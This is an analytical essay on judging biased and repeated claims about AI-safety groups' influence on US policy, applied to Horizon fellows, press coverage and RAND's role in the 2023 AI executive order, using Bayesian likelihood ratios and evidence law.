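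### What talk can convey when it costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from someone who has a stake in the answer and can say anything without penalty. The speaker knows the truth, and the listener knows which way the speaker leans. The speaker never reveals the exact truth. At best, the listener learns which of a few broad ranges it falls in, and the ranges get wider as the two people's interests move apart.

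A simple version shows why. Suppose a group's true influence on a law is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the group wants its donor to believe a number 10 points above the truth. If the donor took precise figures at face value, the group would always add 10, so the donor can't take them at face value. Two vague messages can still be credible, "a little" for anything below 30 and "a lot" for anything above. The donor then estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A group whose influence is exactly 30 would like the donor to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 30 a group prefers "a little" and above 30 it prefers "a lot", so it has no reason to lie.

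If the group wants the donor's estimate to be only 5 points too high, three different messages can still be informative. If it wants the estimate to be 25 points or more too high, the donor learns nothing from anything the group says.

Coefficient Giving's yearly reviews resemble this kind of communication. Berger wrote at different times that grantees had "contributed to" a policy, "helped drive" it or "led the charge". Those phrases plausibly rank the grantees' parts from small to large. A reader can take that ranking seriously without assuming that a policy would have failed without the grantees who "led the charge". The White House memo about shrimp and families is closer to the other extreme. Its author wanted readers to think as badly of effective altruists as possible, whatever the truth, so the strength of its language doesn't indicate how much influence they had.

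The model assumes that the speaker knows the truth and that the listener knows how far the speaker wants to push the estimate. These assumptions often fail in this dispute. An advocate may have no idea whether a briefing changed a senator's mind, and an outsider has to guess how far the advocate wants to push. Both problems make advocates' claims less informative than the model implies.

### When a biased adviser says something unexpected

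Biased sources can still be useful. Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, modelled a decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice and found that consulting an adviser who shares one's own leanings can be rational. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. A leader learns little when an adviser who nearly always favours intervention recommends another one. But if that adviser opposes an intervention, it is a stronger warning that something is badly wrong with the plan than a neutral adviser's doubts would be.

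The opponent in the worked example is an adviser of this kind. Suppose a reporter asks the opponent whether the safety group was behind the provision, and the opponent has to answer yes or no. The chance of a "no" is 10% if the group was necessary and 25% if it wasn't, so the ratio is 0.4 and a "no" lowers the estimate from 20% to 9%. A "yes" raises it by only 3 points, to 23%. The evaluator will hear a "yes" about 78 times in 100 and will learn little from it.

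Calvert's result also suggests that an evaluator who doubts that a group mattered will learn most from people who would like to share that doubt, such as a senator's aides who want credit for their own office. If even they say the group was necessary, the evaluator has good reason to change position. Further accusations from people who always accuse the group of influence would move the estimate much less.

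There is some evidence that ordinary people make this kind of adjustment. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspapers' endorsements of political candidates and found that readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate. But a left-leaning paper's endorsement of the Democrat had less effect than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper, and a right-leaning paper's endorsement of the Republican was likewise less effective. The study measured how much voters trusted each endorsement, not how much they should have. Still, it suggests that voters allow for a bias when they know about it, but readers of a story about AI lobbying often don't know who gains from the story.

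An unexpected statement is informative only if it runs against the speaker's interest at the time. Sriram Krishnan's claim that the safety lobby had lost its influence did not run against his. Silence is also weaker evidence than an explicit "no", because an opponent who hasn't accused anyone may never have read the provision.

### Statements against interest

Courts have long used a version of the same idea. American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. One exception in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers statements against interest, which could harm the speaker so much that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them. The speaker might risk losing money, losing a legal claim or being prosecuted.

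The Supreme Court explained the limits of the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted carrying it but said it was for Williamson. The Court accepted that even people who "are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves falsely (the opinion is on FindLaw). But it held that this doesn't make the rest of a confession more credible, because mixing falsehood with a damaging truth is one of the best ways to lie. A suspect who admits to driving the car may name someone else in the hope of leniency.

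Evaluators often make the mistake that the Court warned against, which is to treat an unflattering admission as a reason to believe the flattering claims that accompany it. The former employee who described the closure of the Center for AI Policy admitted that the group had hired badly and that nobody really knew what it had achieved. Those admissions are more believable because they are unflattering. But they don't make it more likely that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits, a flattering claim in the same account that needs its own evidence. Likewise, Berger's concession that a castle was a bad purchase gives readers no new reason to believe what he says about housing reform.

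Whether a statement is against its speaker's interest depends on the circumstances. The Tenth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, considered a murder case in which an accomplice had incriminated himself and the defendant while talking to a fellow inmate. It held that the trial judge had been wrong to exclude the whole statement, and repeated the Supreme Court's instruction to consider "all the surrounding circumstances". Those include the audience, since a suspect who confesses to the police may be trying to please them in the hope of a lighter sentence, which a fellow inmate can't offer.

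A fellowship director who says "our fellow drafted that clause" could damage the fellowship if the listener is an ethics office, but could raise money if the listener is a donor. A private remark isn't necessarily against the speaker's interest. This matters for the recorded remark by RAND's chief executive, since employees like to hear that their work mattered. The evaluator should be able to name what the speaker stood to lose, and to whom.

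Under the rule, courts also judge the risk to the speaker as it stood when the person spoke. An advocate who claimed part of the credit for a popular executive order in 2023 risked little. Critics might use the same claim against the advocate in 2026, but that later harm can't have made the advocate more careful in 2023.

Even a statement against the speaker's own interest needs checking. When a defendant or prosecutor offers this kind of confession in a criminal trial, the current rule requires the court to consider any evidence that supports or undermines it. The speaker can be sincere and still be wrong. The senator's aide in the worked example might believe that the office would have dropped the provision, without knowing that the senator had promised a colleague to keep it.

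### Showing some documents and withholding others

The speakers considered so far could say anything. A group releasing its emails is more constrained, because it can choose which ones to release but can't easily alter them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this situation using a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, the buyer should assume the worst about it. A salesman with the best product therefore discloses everything. One with the second-best product then does the same, so that buyers don't mistake it for something worse, and so on until everyone discloses.

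Full disclosure of this kind is rare in the dispute over AI laws, partly because groups can hide the fact that they are withholding something. People also disagree about what the worst undisclosed fact would be. Coefficient Giving says that its grantmakers see private information about what grantees achieved. For a donor, the worst such information could show is that a grant did nothing, while for a critic of the safety community it is that a grant changed a law. A funder that addresses both audiences has a reason to withhold the information in either case, so an evaluator can infer little from its refusal to publish.

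Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the case between these models, where people can lie but lying has some downside for them. Most public statements about AI policy fit this case, including the answer Senator Young's office gave about its fellow's work, since colleagues could have contradicted it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts out of many. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the least impressive fact shown. Founders Pledge refers donors to a list of Horizon fellows and their accomplishments. If a programme with 100 fellows and alumni shows donors its ten best results, the other 90 people did no better than the least impressive of the ten. Averaging the ten results would greatly exaggerate the programme's effect.

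The same reasoning applies to investigations by critics, who also have limited space and pick their strongest material. Politico's 2023 article on Horizon identified no clause that a fellow had written. A reporter who had found one would almost certainly have printed it, so the reporter probably found none. That is only weak evidence that no such clause existed, because congressional drafts are private and a diligent reporter could easily miss one.

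### When enemies agree

When a safety group and its fiercest critics both say that the group shaped a law, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. They disagree about whether the influence was good, but both benefit if people believe it was large. The critics need a powerful opponent to accuse, and an impressive record helps the group raise money.

The Washington Examiner and Founders Pledge, for example, want opposite things to happen to Horizon, but their wording is almost the same. The Examiner's headline said that Horizon had "secured influence", and Founders Pledge told donors that more money for it "can secure additional impact".

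Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) models a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, and in that case a long enough debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth. The first result is too strong to apply literally, because the model's experts both know everything relevant, while a second accuser may have an email that the first one lacked. The right question is still whether the two sources lean the same way on the point at issue.

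The worked example shows how little such agreement adds. An accusation with a ratio of 1.2 and a boast with a ratio of 1.6 combine to 1.92 if they are independent, and lift the estimate from 20% to about 32%. They are often not independent. If the accuser learned of the group's role by reading its boast, the accusation adds almost nothing and the estimate stays near 29%. Fairfield and Charman treated the former president's and the finance official's accounts as a single piece of evidence for this reason, since the two had presumably discussed the matter with each other. (Copied news reports raise the same problem on a larger scale.)

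If both people are asked directly and both say that the group wasn't necessary, the estimate falls from 20% to about 4%, because each "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and together they have a ratio of 0.16. These denials are good evidence that the group didn't have great influence, even though the same two enemies' claims that it did are poor evidence.

Agreement is also valuable when one side would rather deny the fact. RAND had nothing to gain from confirming to Bordelon that Alstott's email about licensing existed, so the email almost certainly exists. That agreement doesn't extend to whether the email changed any bill.

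Matching details can also make motivated claims more credible. An accuser and a fundraiser both have reasons to exaggerate the community's influence, but they are unlikely to invent the same meeting, clause and aide if neither could have got these details from the other.

### Objections

A motive doesn't refute a claim, and a critic could object that this method attacks the speaker instead of the argument. But the accusation in the example still raised the estimate slightly. An accusation can lower the estimate only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, so it is a mistake to conclude that a charge must be false because its source is self-interested. Motives can even improve the evidence, since a company that wants to discredit safety groups has a reason to pay for months of research into their grants, which a neutral party might never do.

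The documents that such research turns up, such as tax filings, are equally good evidence in a hostile article or a friendly one. An evaluator should therefore rate an article's documents and claims separately. Alstott's email is strong evidence that congressional staff had received a proposal. As evidence that the proposal changed a bill, the same email might have a ratio of only 1.5, because a researcher with a proposal would have sent it to staff whether or not anyone was going to use it. The article's headline adds hardly any evidence once the evaluator has counted the documents it is based on. Hostility does affect which documents an article includes, so the evaluator should look for the replies, earlier drafts and emails that it left out.

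The hardest objection to answer is that the ratios are guesses. Nobody has counted how often opponents make false accusations about AI laws, and 75% could as easily be 60% or 90%. Fairfield and Charman concede that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning qualitative evidence into probabilities, that putting numbers on vague judgments can make them look precise, and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the conclusion when the evidence points both ways. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others.

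The statistician I. J. Good thought that people can't reliably notice a change in confidence smaller than the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, a ratio of about 1.25. The accusation's ratio of 1.2 is below that limit, so the move from 20% to 23% is too small for anyone to judge reliably. An evaluator should leave the estimate at 20%.

Defenders of the method, including Bennett, Charman and Fairfield in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021), think its critics undervalue it. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett passes on a colleague's argument that researchers have to make these judgements anyway and that the formal method makes them visible. Someone who writes that a senator's silence "speaks volumes" has implicitly assigned it a high ratio, and writing down the number lets other people dispute it. If a critic and a defender of Horizon reach different conclusions, they can see whether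 they disagree about the prior or about how often an innocent office would refuse to comment.

To reflect uncertainty, the next table gives each statement a range of ratios instead of a single number. It also shows the estimates that result from three different priors.

| Statement | Range of ratios | Prior of 10% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's accusation | 1 to 1.5 | 10–14% | 20–27% | 40–50% |
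| Boast to donors | 1.2 to 2 | 12–18% | 23–33% | 44–57% |
| Costly admission | 4 to 20 | 31–69% | 50–83% | 73–93% |

Across the whole table, no accusation moves the estimate by more than 10 points, and none makes it more likely than not that the group was necessary. Two people who start from 10% and 40% will still be far apart after hearing an accusation. The admission against interest moves every estimate a long way, but someone who began at 10% could end up on either side of 50%, so the admission alone can't settle the question for that person.

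The admission's range is wide because its ratio depends heavily on how often people make such an admission falsely, a small number that is hard to judge. If they do so 6% of the time rather than 3%, the ratio halves to 5 and the estimate drops from 71% to 56%. At 1%, the ratio is 30 and the estimate is 88%. The most useful thing an evaluator can do with a striking admission is therefore to look for innocent reasons why someone might have made it.

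The prior also needs to be justified. A prior of 20% might be reasonable for a group that campaigned on a bill for years, but the earlier calculation gave a single fellow only about a 5% chance of having changed a law. An accusation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises that 5% to 6%, and even an admission against the speaker's interest, with a ratio of 10, raises it only to about 34%.

### Swapping the names

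An evaluator can follow all these steps and still choose ratios that favour one side. Whether people find innocent or sinister explanations for the safety community's silences will depend on whether they already like it. In an experiment presented at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, participants chose between two sources with opposing biases before guessing an unknown fact. They often chose the less useful source, and their most common mistake was to prefer the one biased towards what they already believed. Calvert showed that this preference is sometimes rational, but the participants followed it even when it wasn't.

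As one check, the evaluator can change each safety group in the evidence to an industry group and vice versa, leave everything else the same, and rate the evidence again. If the ratio changes, the evaluator has to point to a fact that justifies the difference or change one of the ratings.

Senator Rounds had one congressional fellow from Horizon and another from the AAAS programme, which Microsoft and other technology companies had partly funded. Suppose he had then introduced a bill that his critics disliked and had refused to say who drafted it. A critic who would infer Open Philanthropy's influence from a strict bill should be equally ready to infer Microsoft's from a lenient one, and anyone who would call the AAAS fellow a neutral scientist should ask why the Horizon fellow isn't one too.

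Claims of success need the same treatment. When a safety group says its campaign passed a bill, a sceptic who doubts that Leading the Future's money defeated Alex Bores should be equally ready to ask whether the bill would have passed anyway. Readers can test whether they are equally sceptical of both sides by comparing Wang's and Johnston's investigations, since both rest on webs of connections.

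An evaluator who swaps the names can still reach different conclusions about the two sides. One group may have spent ten times as much or have a record of false claims. A company that would lose billions under a law may have more reason to lie about it than a charity has. Such facts can justify different ratios, as long as they would count the same way against anyone.

The test works poorly when one person rates both versions, because they remember the first rating and can repeat it. It is better to give each version to a separate group of reviewers who don't know the other version exists. If reviewers who see a safety group's name give an accusation an average ratio of 1.2, and those who see a chipmaker's name give it 3, the names account for the difference. Someone with a prior of 20% would end at 23% using the first ratio and 43% using the second.

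## How one report becomes many sources

An evaluator who has settled on a fair likelihood ratio for an accusation will often find that a dozen publications have made the same accusation. Politico's October 2023 investigation of Horizon led to news rewrites, a Fortune newsletter, letters from a senator and, two years later, articles in the Washington Examiner. Much of the apparent agreement that a search for the story now turns up comes from one reporter's work.

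A root source is the first document or witness to which later reports of the same fact can be traced. It usually isn't an article. The root source for the money behind Horizon's first fellows is Open Philanthropy's grant record. The charge that the arrangement was a conflict of interest comes mainly from Bordelon's interview with Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A single article can therefore draw on several root sources, any of which it may share with many other articles.

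### One accusation from 2023 to 2026

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Stretton said that the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress "to potentially write new laws". The New American soon reprinted the quotation and credited Politico. The Daily Caller News Foundation ran its own summary, mostly attributed to Politico. It lets other publishers carry its articles for free, so the summary can appear in other outlets too.

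In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about AI staff paid by outside organisations. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he wrote that "critics" had raised "reasonable concerns" that these fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The footnote to that sentence cites only Bordelon's article, and the same footnote appears in his letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The charge had also changed. Stretton was talking about what fellows might write in Congress, whereas Cruz was asking about executive agencies and described the critics as worried about something already happening.

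In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quoted the "reasonable concerns" line as Senator Cruz's own argument and left out the word "critics". A reader could easily count Cruz as a second source who agreed with the watchdog, but his footnote leads back to the article that quoted the watchdog.

The Washington Examiner had already used Stretton's words in November 2025, without dating them or mentioning Politico. Its version has square brackets around "the" and "industry", where Politico had added them to tidy the sentence. A quotation from a new interview is unlikely to have needed the same edits. The article also said that RAND's Jason Matheny "has been described as" a luminary of effective altruism, but did not attribute the description to Bordelon.

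Most of the later publications also added new information. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), for example, reported Cruz's letters and quoted federal auditors on how little the government knows about these postings.

| Date | Publication | What it repeated | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Lazzaro, in Fortune | Politico's findings on placements and conflicts of interest | Technology companies' lobbying totals |
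| July 2024 | Cruz's letters to agencies | The critics' concerns | An argument from hiring figures; requests for staffing records |
| July 2024 | Axios | The letters | The auditors' remarks |
| November 2025 | Washington Examiner | Stretton's quotation | Horizon's comments; placements by party; questions to Senator Banks's office |
| April 2026 | Washington Examiner | The concerns, as Cruz's argument | Government records on one official's hiring and pay; a statement from that official |

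Cruz mostly asked questions in his letters, which look weightier than the newspaper article because they come from a senator. He observed that agencies had finished the first six months of work under the 2023 executive order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and suggested that the explanation "may be" staff on outside salaries. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, treats the funding as a fact. The agencies' replies could have been new root sources, since Cruz asked for names, duties and written agreements.

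Politico's reporting had set off an official inquiry before. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) notes that Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing similar postings in early 2023 in response to Politico's exposé about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Cruz's letters cite that reporting too.

### The footnotes in Cruz's letter to RAND

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to RAND about its part in drafting the executive order. The letter, also from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), has 32 footnotes. Eleven support the passage on RAND's role and its ties to AI companies, and six of those (11, 12, 13, 17, 18 and 19) cite Bordelon. Note 17 cites an article from February 2024, and the other five cite one from December 2023.

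Notes 11 to 13 support statements about what RAND's chief executive admitted, what a RAND spokesperson said, and what Politico found out about the drafting. The statements are partly independent because the December article drew on different witnesses. If its unnamed sources were wrong, the spokesperson's statement would still stand. But one reporter chose what to use from each witness, so anything Bordelon misunderstood or left out could affect all three statements.

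Cruz's staff used some sources besides Politico. Note 18 also cites Open Philanthropy's grant pages and note 19 cites Horizon's list of fellows, so the grants and placements are well documented without Politico's reporting. For note 14, the staff compared a RAND researcher's Senate testimony with the order, which is new evidence that anyone can check.

Some of the letter's claims go beyond the evidence. It says Matheny "openly admitted" RAND's involvement, although the remark apparently came from an internal meeting. It also calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but it belongs to neither company.

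Other coverage also drew on the December article. A few days later, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon for a Politico newsletter in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, which added a second byline and Bordelon's opinions but no new witness to the drafting. Liberty Nation summarised the article and mistook RAND for a technology company. In 2025, Fox News repeated Politico's account in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, but it also obtained a new statement from RAND about its researchers' contribution, so it has its own root source on that point.

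### The arithmetic of dependent reports

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a safety group changed a provision at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Three reports then appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reporters worked from separate evidence, the new odds are

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

or about 87%. If the second and third reporters copied the first, only one report counts. The odds are then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or about 43%. An evaluator who took ten such copies for ten independent reports would be more than 99.9% sure, on evidence that supports 43%.

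Most sets of reports fall somewhere in between, because later reporters copy some things and discover others. The likelihood ratio for a later report has to take the earlier ones as given. Once the first report was out, how much more likely was the second to appear if the claim is true than if it is false? An outlet that rewrites whatever Politico publishes would have run the story either way, so its ratio is 1. Say that the second reporter started from the first article but also found a former aide who confirmed part of it, and that this deserves a ratio of 1.5. If the third reporter only copied, the odds are

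0.25 × 3 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.125

or about 53%.

Even a rewrite can be slight evidence if the editor checks stories before running them. If an editor would run 60% of true stories and 50% of false ones, the rewrite has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is small enough for an evaluator to ignore.

### Counting root sources

An evaluator can check how much a set of reports relies on the same evidence by listing their factual claims, tracing each claim to its original source, noting any new evidence, and counting the original sources. Each claim needs its own count, because an article may provide new evidence for one claim and repeat earlier reports for another.

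| Assertion | Publications | Root sources |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money paid for Horizon fellows | Politico, Fortune, The New American, Daily Caller News Foundation, Washington Examiner | Open Philanthropy's grant record; its spokesperson |
| Industry is inserting staff into Congress, which is a conflict of interest | Politico, The New American, Washington Examiner | One interview with Stretton |
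| The Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows in Congress | Politico, Fortune, The New American, Washington Examiner | One unsourced sentence in Politico |
| The government repaid Georgetown University for a White House adviser's salary | Washington Examiner | Government records |

One of the best root sources supports a claim that only one publication has made. The Washington Examiner used a freedom of information request to show that Matheny, while working in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, which weakens any suggestion that CSET's donors paid for his time in government. The records the Examiner obtained are independent of Politico, but they concern one adviser and don't cover Horizon's fellows.

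### A shared mistake about the law

When publications don't credit each other, identical wording and shared errors are the best signs of copying. Agreement on a correct fact is a poor sign, because everyone who looks up the same grant will report the same sum. Suppose a reporter working alone would make a particular mistake 5% of the time, and one who copies without checking would repeat it 90% of the time. The mistake is then 18 times as likely to appear in a copied article as in an independent one. A correct statement would appear 95% of the time in independent work and nearly always in a copy, so finding one barely helps distinguish the two.

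Some errors can help trace a later article to a particular rewrite. Politico reported a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety, but The New American gave the amount as $5.2 billion. Any later article with the larger figure probably derives from The New American's. Similarly, the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that Sam Altman led a "$50 fundraising effort" for Moskovitz's company Asana, where Politico had $50 million.

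The statement about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act is a more serious test because it concerns whether the fellowships are legal. Politico wrote that the 1970 Act "lets nonprofits like Horizon cover the salaries of fellows working on Capitol Hill" and in the federal government. Four days later, Lazzaro used almost the same sentence without "like Horizon". The Washington Examiner reworded it in 2025 but kept the claim about Congress.

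The text of the Act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, doesn't support that claim. It allows certain outside organisations to assign employees to a "Federal agency". The definition covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but it doesn't list members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office doesn't seem similar to the bodies listed. The statement appears to be right about federal agencies and wrong about Congress. Lazzaro's explanation of why the congressional fellowships are legal, cited earlier, needs the same correction.

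Cruz's letters correctly describe the Act as a way to place people in federal agencies, and they cite the statute. Within one paragraph, Cruz's staff took an accusation from Politico and the description of the law from the statute, so it is too crude to judge a whole document as "independent" or not.

Congress accepts fellows paid by outside sponsors but limits what they may work on. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says they shouldn't have duties that benefit their sponsor. In its example, a drug company's scientist may join the Science Committee's staff as long as the scientist doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* says that if a single company, individual or industry supplies most of a fellow's funding, the fellow may not work on issues related to that funder's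 interest.

Stretton's objection closely resembles what the Senate already requires. For Horizon's Senate fellows in 2023, the legal questions were whether most of their pay came from a single funder, as the rule uses the term, and whether a philanthropist's concern about AI counts as an "interest". A reporter who believed the 1970 Act had settled the matter had no reason to ask either question.

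### Why some funders get more coverage

Counting root sources corrects for repetition, but coverage is still distorted because reporters can only investigate what they can find. Bordelon used the biographies on Horizon's website to learn where many fellows worked, and took other details from Open Philanthropy's pages. Few of the other organisations that pay for congressional staff are as easy to investigate. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside many other programmes, whose sponsors include geologists, veterans and universities.

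Stretton's own organisation had shown how hard the search can be. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* examined all 2,014 forms on Senate fellows that were publicly available in April 2016. The forms weren't online, so reading them meant visiting a Senate office during business hours. About 27% didn't identify who was paying the fellow, and some senators had filed no forms for fellows they employed. The House kept no such records.

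POGO still found some striking cases. In one, the contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory had paid for at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. Alexander later chaired the subcommittee that decides the laboratory's funding, and in 2015 he led an effort to exempt it and similar laboratories from a law on technology spending. The contractor's fellow at the time earned $168,000 a year and said the job included co-writing legislation. Like the critics' evidence against Horizon, this is strong evidence of funding and placement, but it doesn't show whether Alexander would have acted differently without the fellows.

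The number of stories about a funder depends on how much it does and on how easily reporters can document what it does. Suppose a philanthropy and an industry each have 20 placements that affect policy, but reporters can document 16 of the philanthropy's and only 2 of the industry's. If each documented placement leads to one story, the philanthropy will look eight times as influential as the industry, although their influence is equal.

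Some figures on corporate lobbying are public. Lazzaro put the 2022 federal lobbying costs of five large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, at almost $69 million, about 24 times Open Philanthropy's grant for Horizon's first class. That comparison doesn't show who had more influence, since lobbying covers many subjects besides AI. But a reporter can't identify an aide or an office from a spending total, so it is much less useful for a story than a fellow's online biography.

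Journalists also cover industry's influence when they can trace it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* connected the campaign against AI laws to former staff of one Republican consulting firm. Some of the safety community's donors are hard to identify. The Washington Examiner reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients, had allocated millions of dollars to Horizon. Those clients have attracted far less attention than Moskovitz and Tuna, so the coverage may exaggerate both the couple's share of Horizon's funding and Horizon's share of influence in Congress.

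An evaluator can reduce this bias by starting with a Senate office instead of a funder. Senate Rule 41, which Budget Counsel reproduces, requires a report on who pays each outside-funded staff member and how much. The 2023 forms from Senator Heinrich's and Senator Rounds's offices should show Horizon's fellows and everyone else with an outside salary, if the offices filed them.

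## Testing the claims about RAND and the 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 is the best-documented case in the dispute. RAND's chief executive told staff about the think tank's part in the order, its spokesperson described that part to a reporter, and Senator Cruz made an accusation about it. The order and RAND's testimony to Congress are both public, so anyone can compare them.

People who say that RAND "shaped" the order may mean that its researchers helped write it, that RAND came up with provisions in it, or that RAND's donors decided what RAND should propose. Each claim needs its own evidence, and that evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

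### What the order required

The order fills 36 pages and covers workers' rights, civil rights, privacy and much else. The dispute about RAND concerns section 4, on safety and security, and especially the reporting rules in section 4.2.

Those rules applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples are models that help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Developers had to tell the government what training runs they had under way or planned, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and how they protected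 both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. They covered clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general model threshold in

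10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days.

Section 4.2 only required companies to file reports, and a company that filed them could release any model. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". But the general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ operations, which RAND's Jeff Alstott had told senators was several times more than any AI system had used, so at first it could only apply to models that companies were still planning.

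### Whether RAND helped to write it

In late October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, Jason Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organisation's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action that the White House would probably take the following week. He was speaking to staff rather than opponents or donors, but a chief executive has good reason to tell staff that their work matters. "Informed" is also an easy standard to meet, since an official who reads one RAND paper has been informed by it. On the other hand, some listeners presumably knew what RAND had sent to the White House, so a baseless claim would have been embarrassing. The remark is decent evidence that RAND's work reached the people preparing the order. Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND "assisted the White House in drafting" it, which is more than the quoted words support.

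Politico's December 2023 report was more specific. According to Cruz's account of it, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. If that is right, RAND contributed to the text of the order. But the claim depends on what people told one reporter, and their motives are unknown. A colleague proud of the work or an official who resented RAND's access could have exaggerated RAND's role.

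RAND's spokesperson gave Politico a narrower description, which Cruz summarised as "initial recommendations for some provisions" of the order. Cruz accused the spokesperson of minimising RAND's role, and he may have been right. RAND was facing an article about its ties to billionaires and had reason to play down its part, so the statement is a reliable minimum. If a spokesperson in this position would concede this much 40% of the time when it was true and 2% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 20. That raises a prior of 30% to about 90%. The prior should arguably be higher, because RAND runs four research centres for the federal government and agencies routinely ask it for technical help.

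The two accounts agree that RAND made recommendations but disagree about how much it wrote. Some later coverage claimed more than either. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which relied on Politico, said RAND's work included "drafting the final documents". It named no new witness, so an evaluator should ignore the stronger wording.

So RAND almost certainly advised the White House on provisions of the order. There is perhaps an 85% chance that it also supplied draft text, because Politico reported that it did and the spokesperson's description is compatible with that.

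### Cruz's comparison of six recommendations

Cruz also argued from a preference match, which is agreement between what a group asked for and what a law contains. He wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Alstott (2023) presented them to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The table compares the six recommendations with section 4 of the order.

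| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters; planned rules on identity and reporting cover only foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them safe from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have; the order sets no minimum | Partial |
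| Independent assessors review these models before training and release, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results; agencies develop testing tools | Slight |
| Companies and agencies get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | Nothing similar | None |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and synthesis machines check their customers | Officials write a screening framework that includes customer checks; federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers who follow it | Partial |
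| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers dangerous sequences, with no set length | Partial |

Section 4 adopts none of the six recommendations in full and omits one entirely. Cruz's count is correct only if "captures" means "touches on the same subject", and by that standard a long order will match many people's wishes. Suppose any recommendation about AI has a 60% chance of touching on something in the order. A group with six recommendations then has a 0.6⁶, or about 5%, chance of matching on all of them by luck. Among 30 such groups, the chance that at least one matches on all six is 76%.

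Politico had already pointed to RAND, so Cruz didn't search through 30 groups for the best match. But he could choose among RAND's lists of proposals, because Matheny had given Congress different ones in March and April. The April list included AI chips that someone could slow down remotely and safeguards built into the chips, and Section 4 contains neither. A fair test would score everything RAND proposed that year.

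The test would also score other groups' statements against the order. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the record of the September hearing, lists two other witnesses: Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Dewey Murdick of CSET. If Allen's written statement matches the order as well as Alstott's does, the RAND match is weak evidence that RAND influenced the order. A match with Murdick's statement would be harder to interpret, because CSET shares a major funder with RAND.

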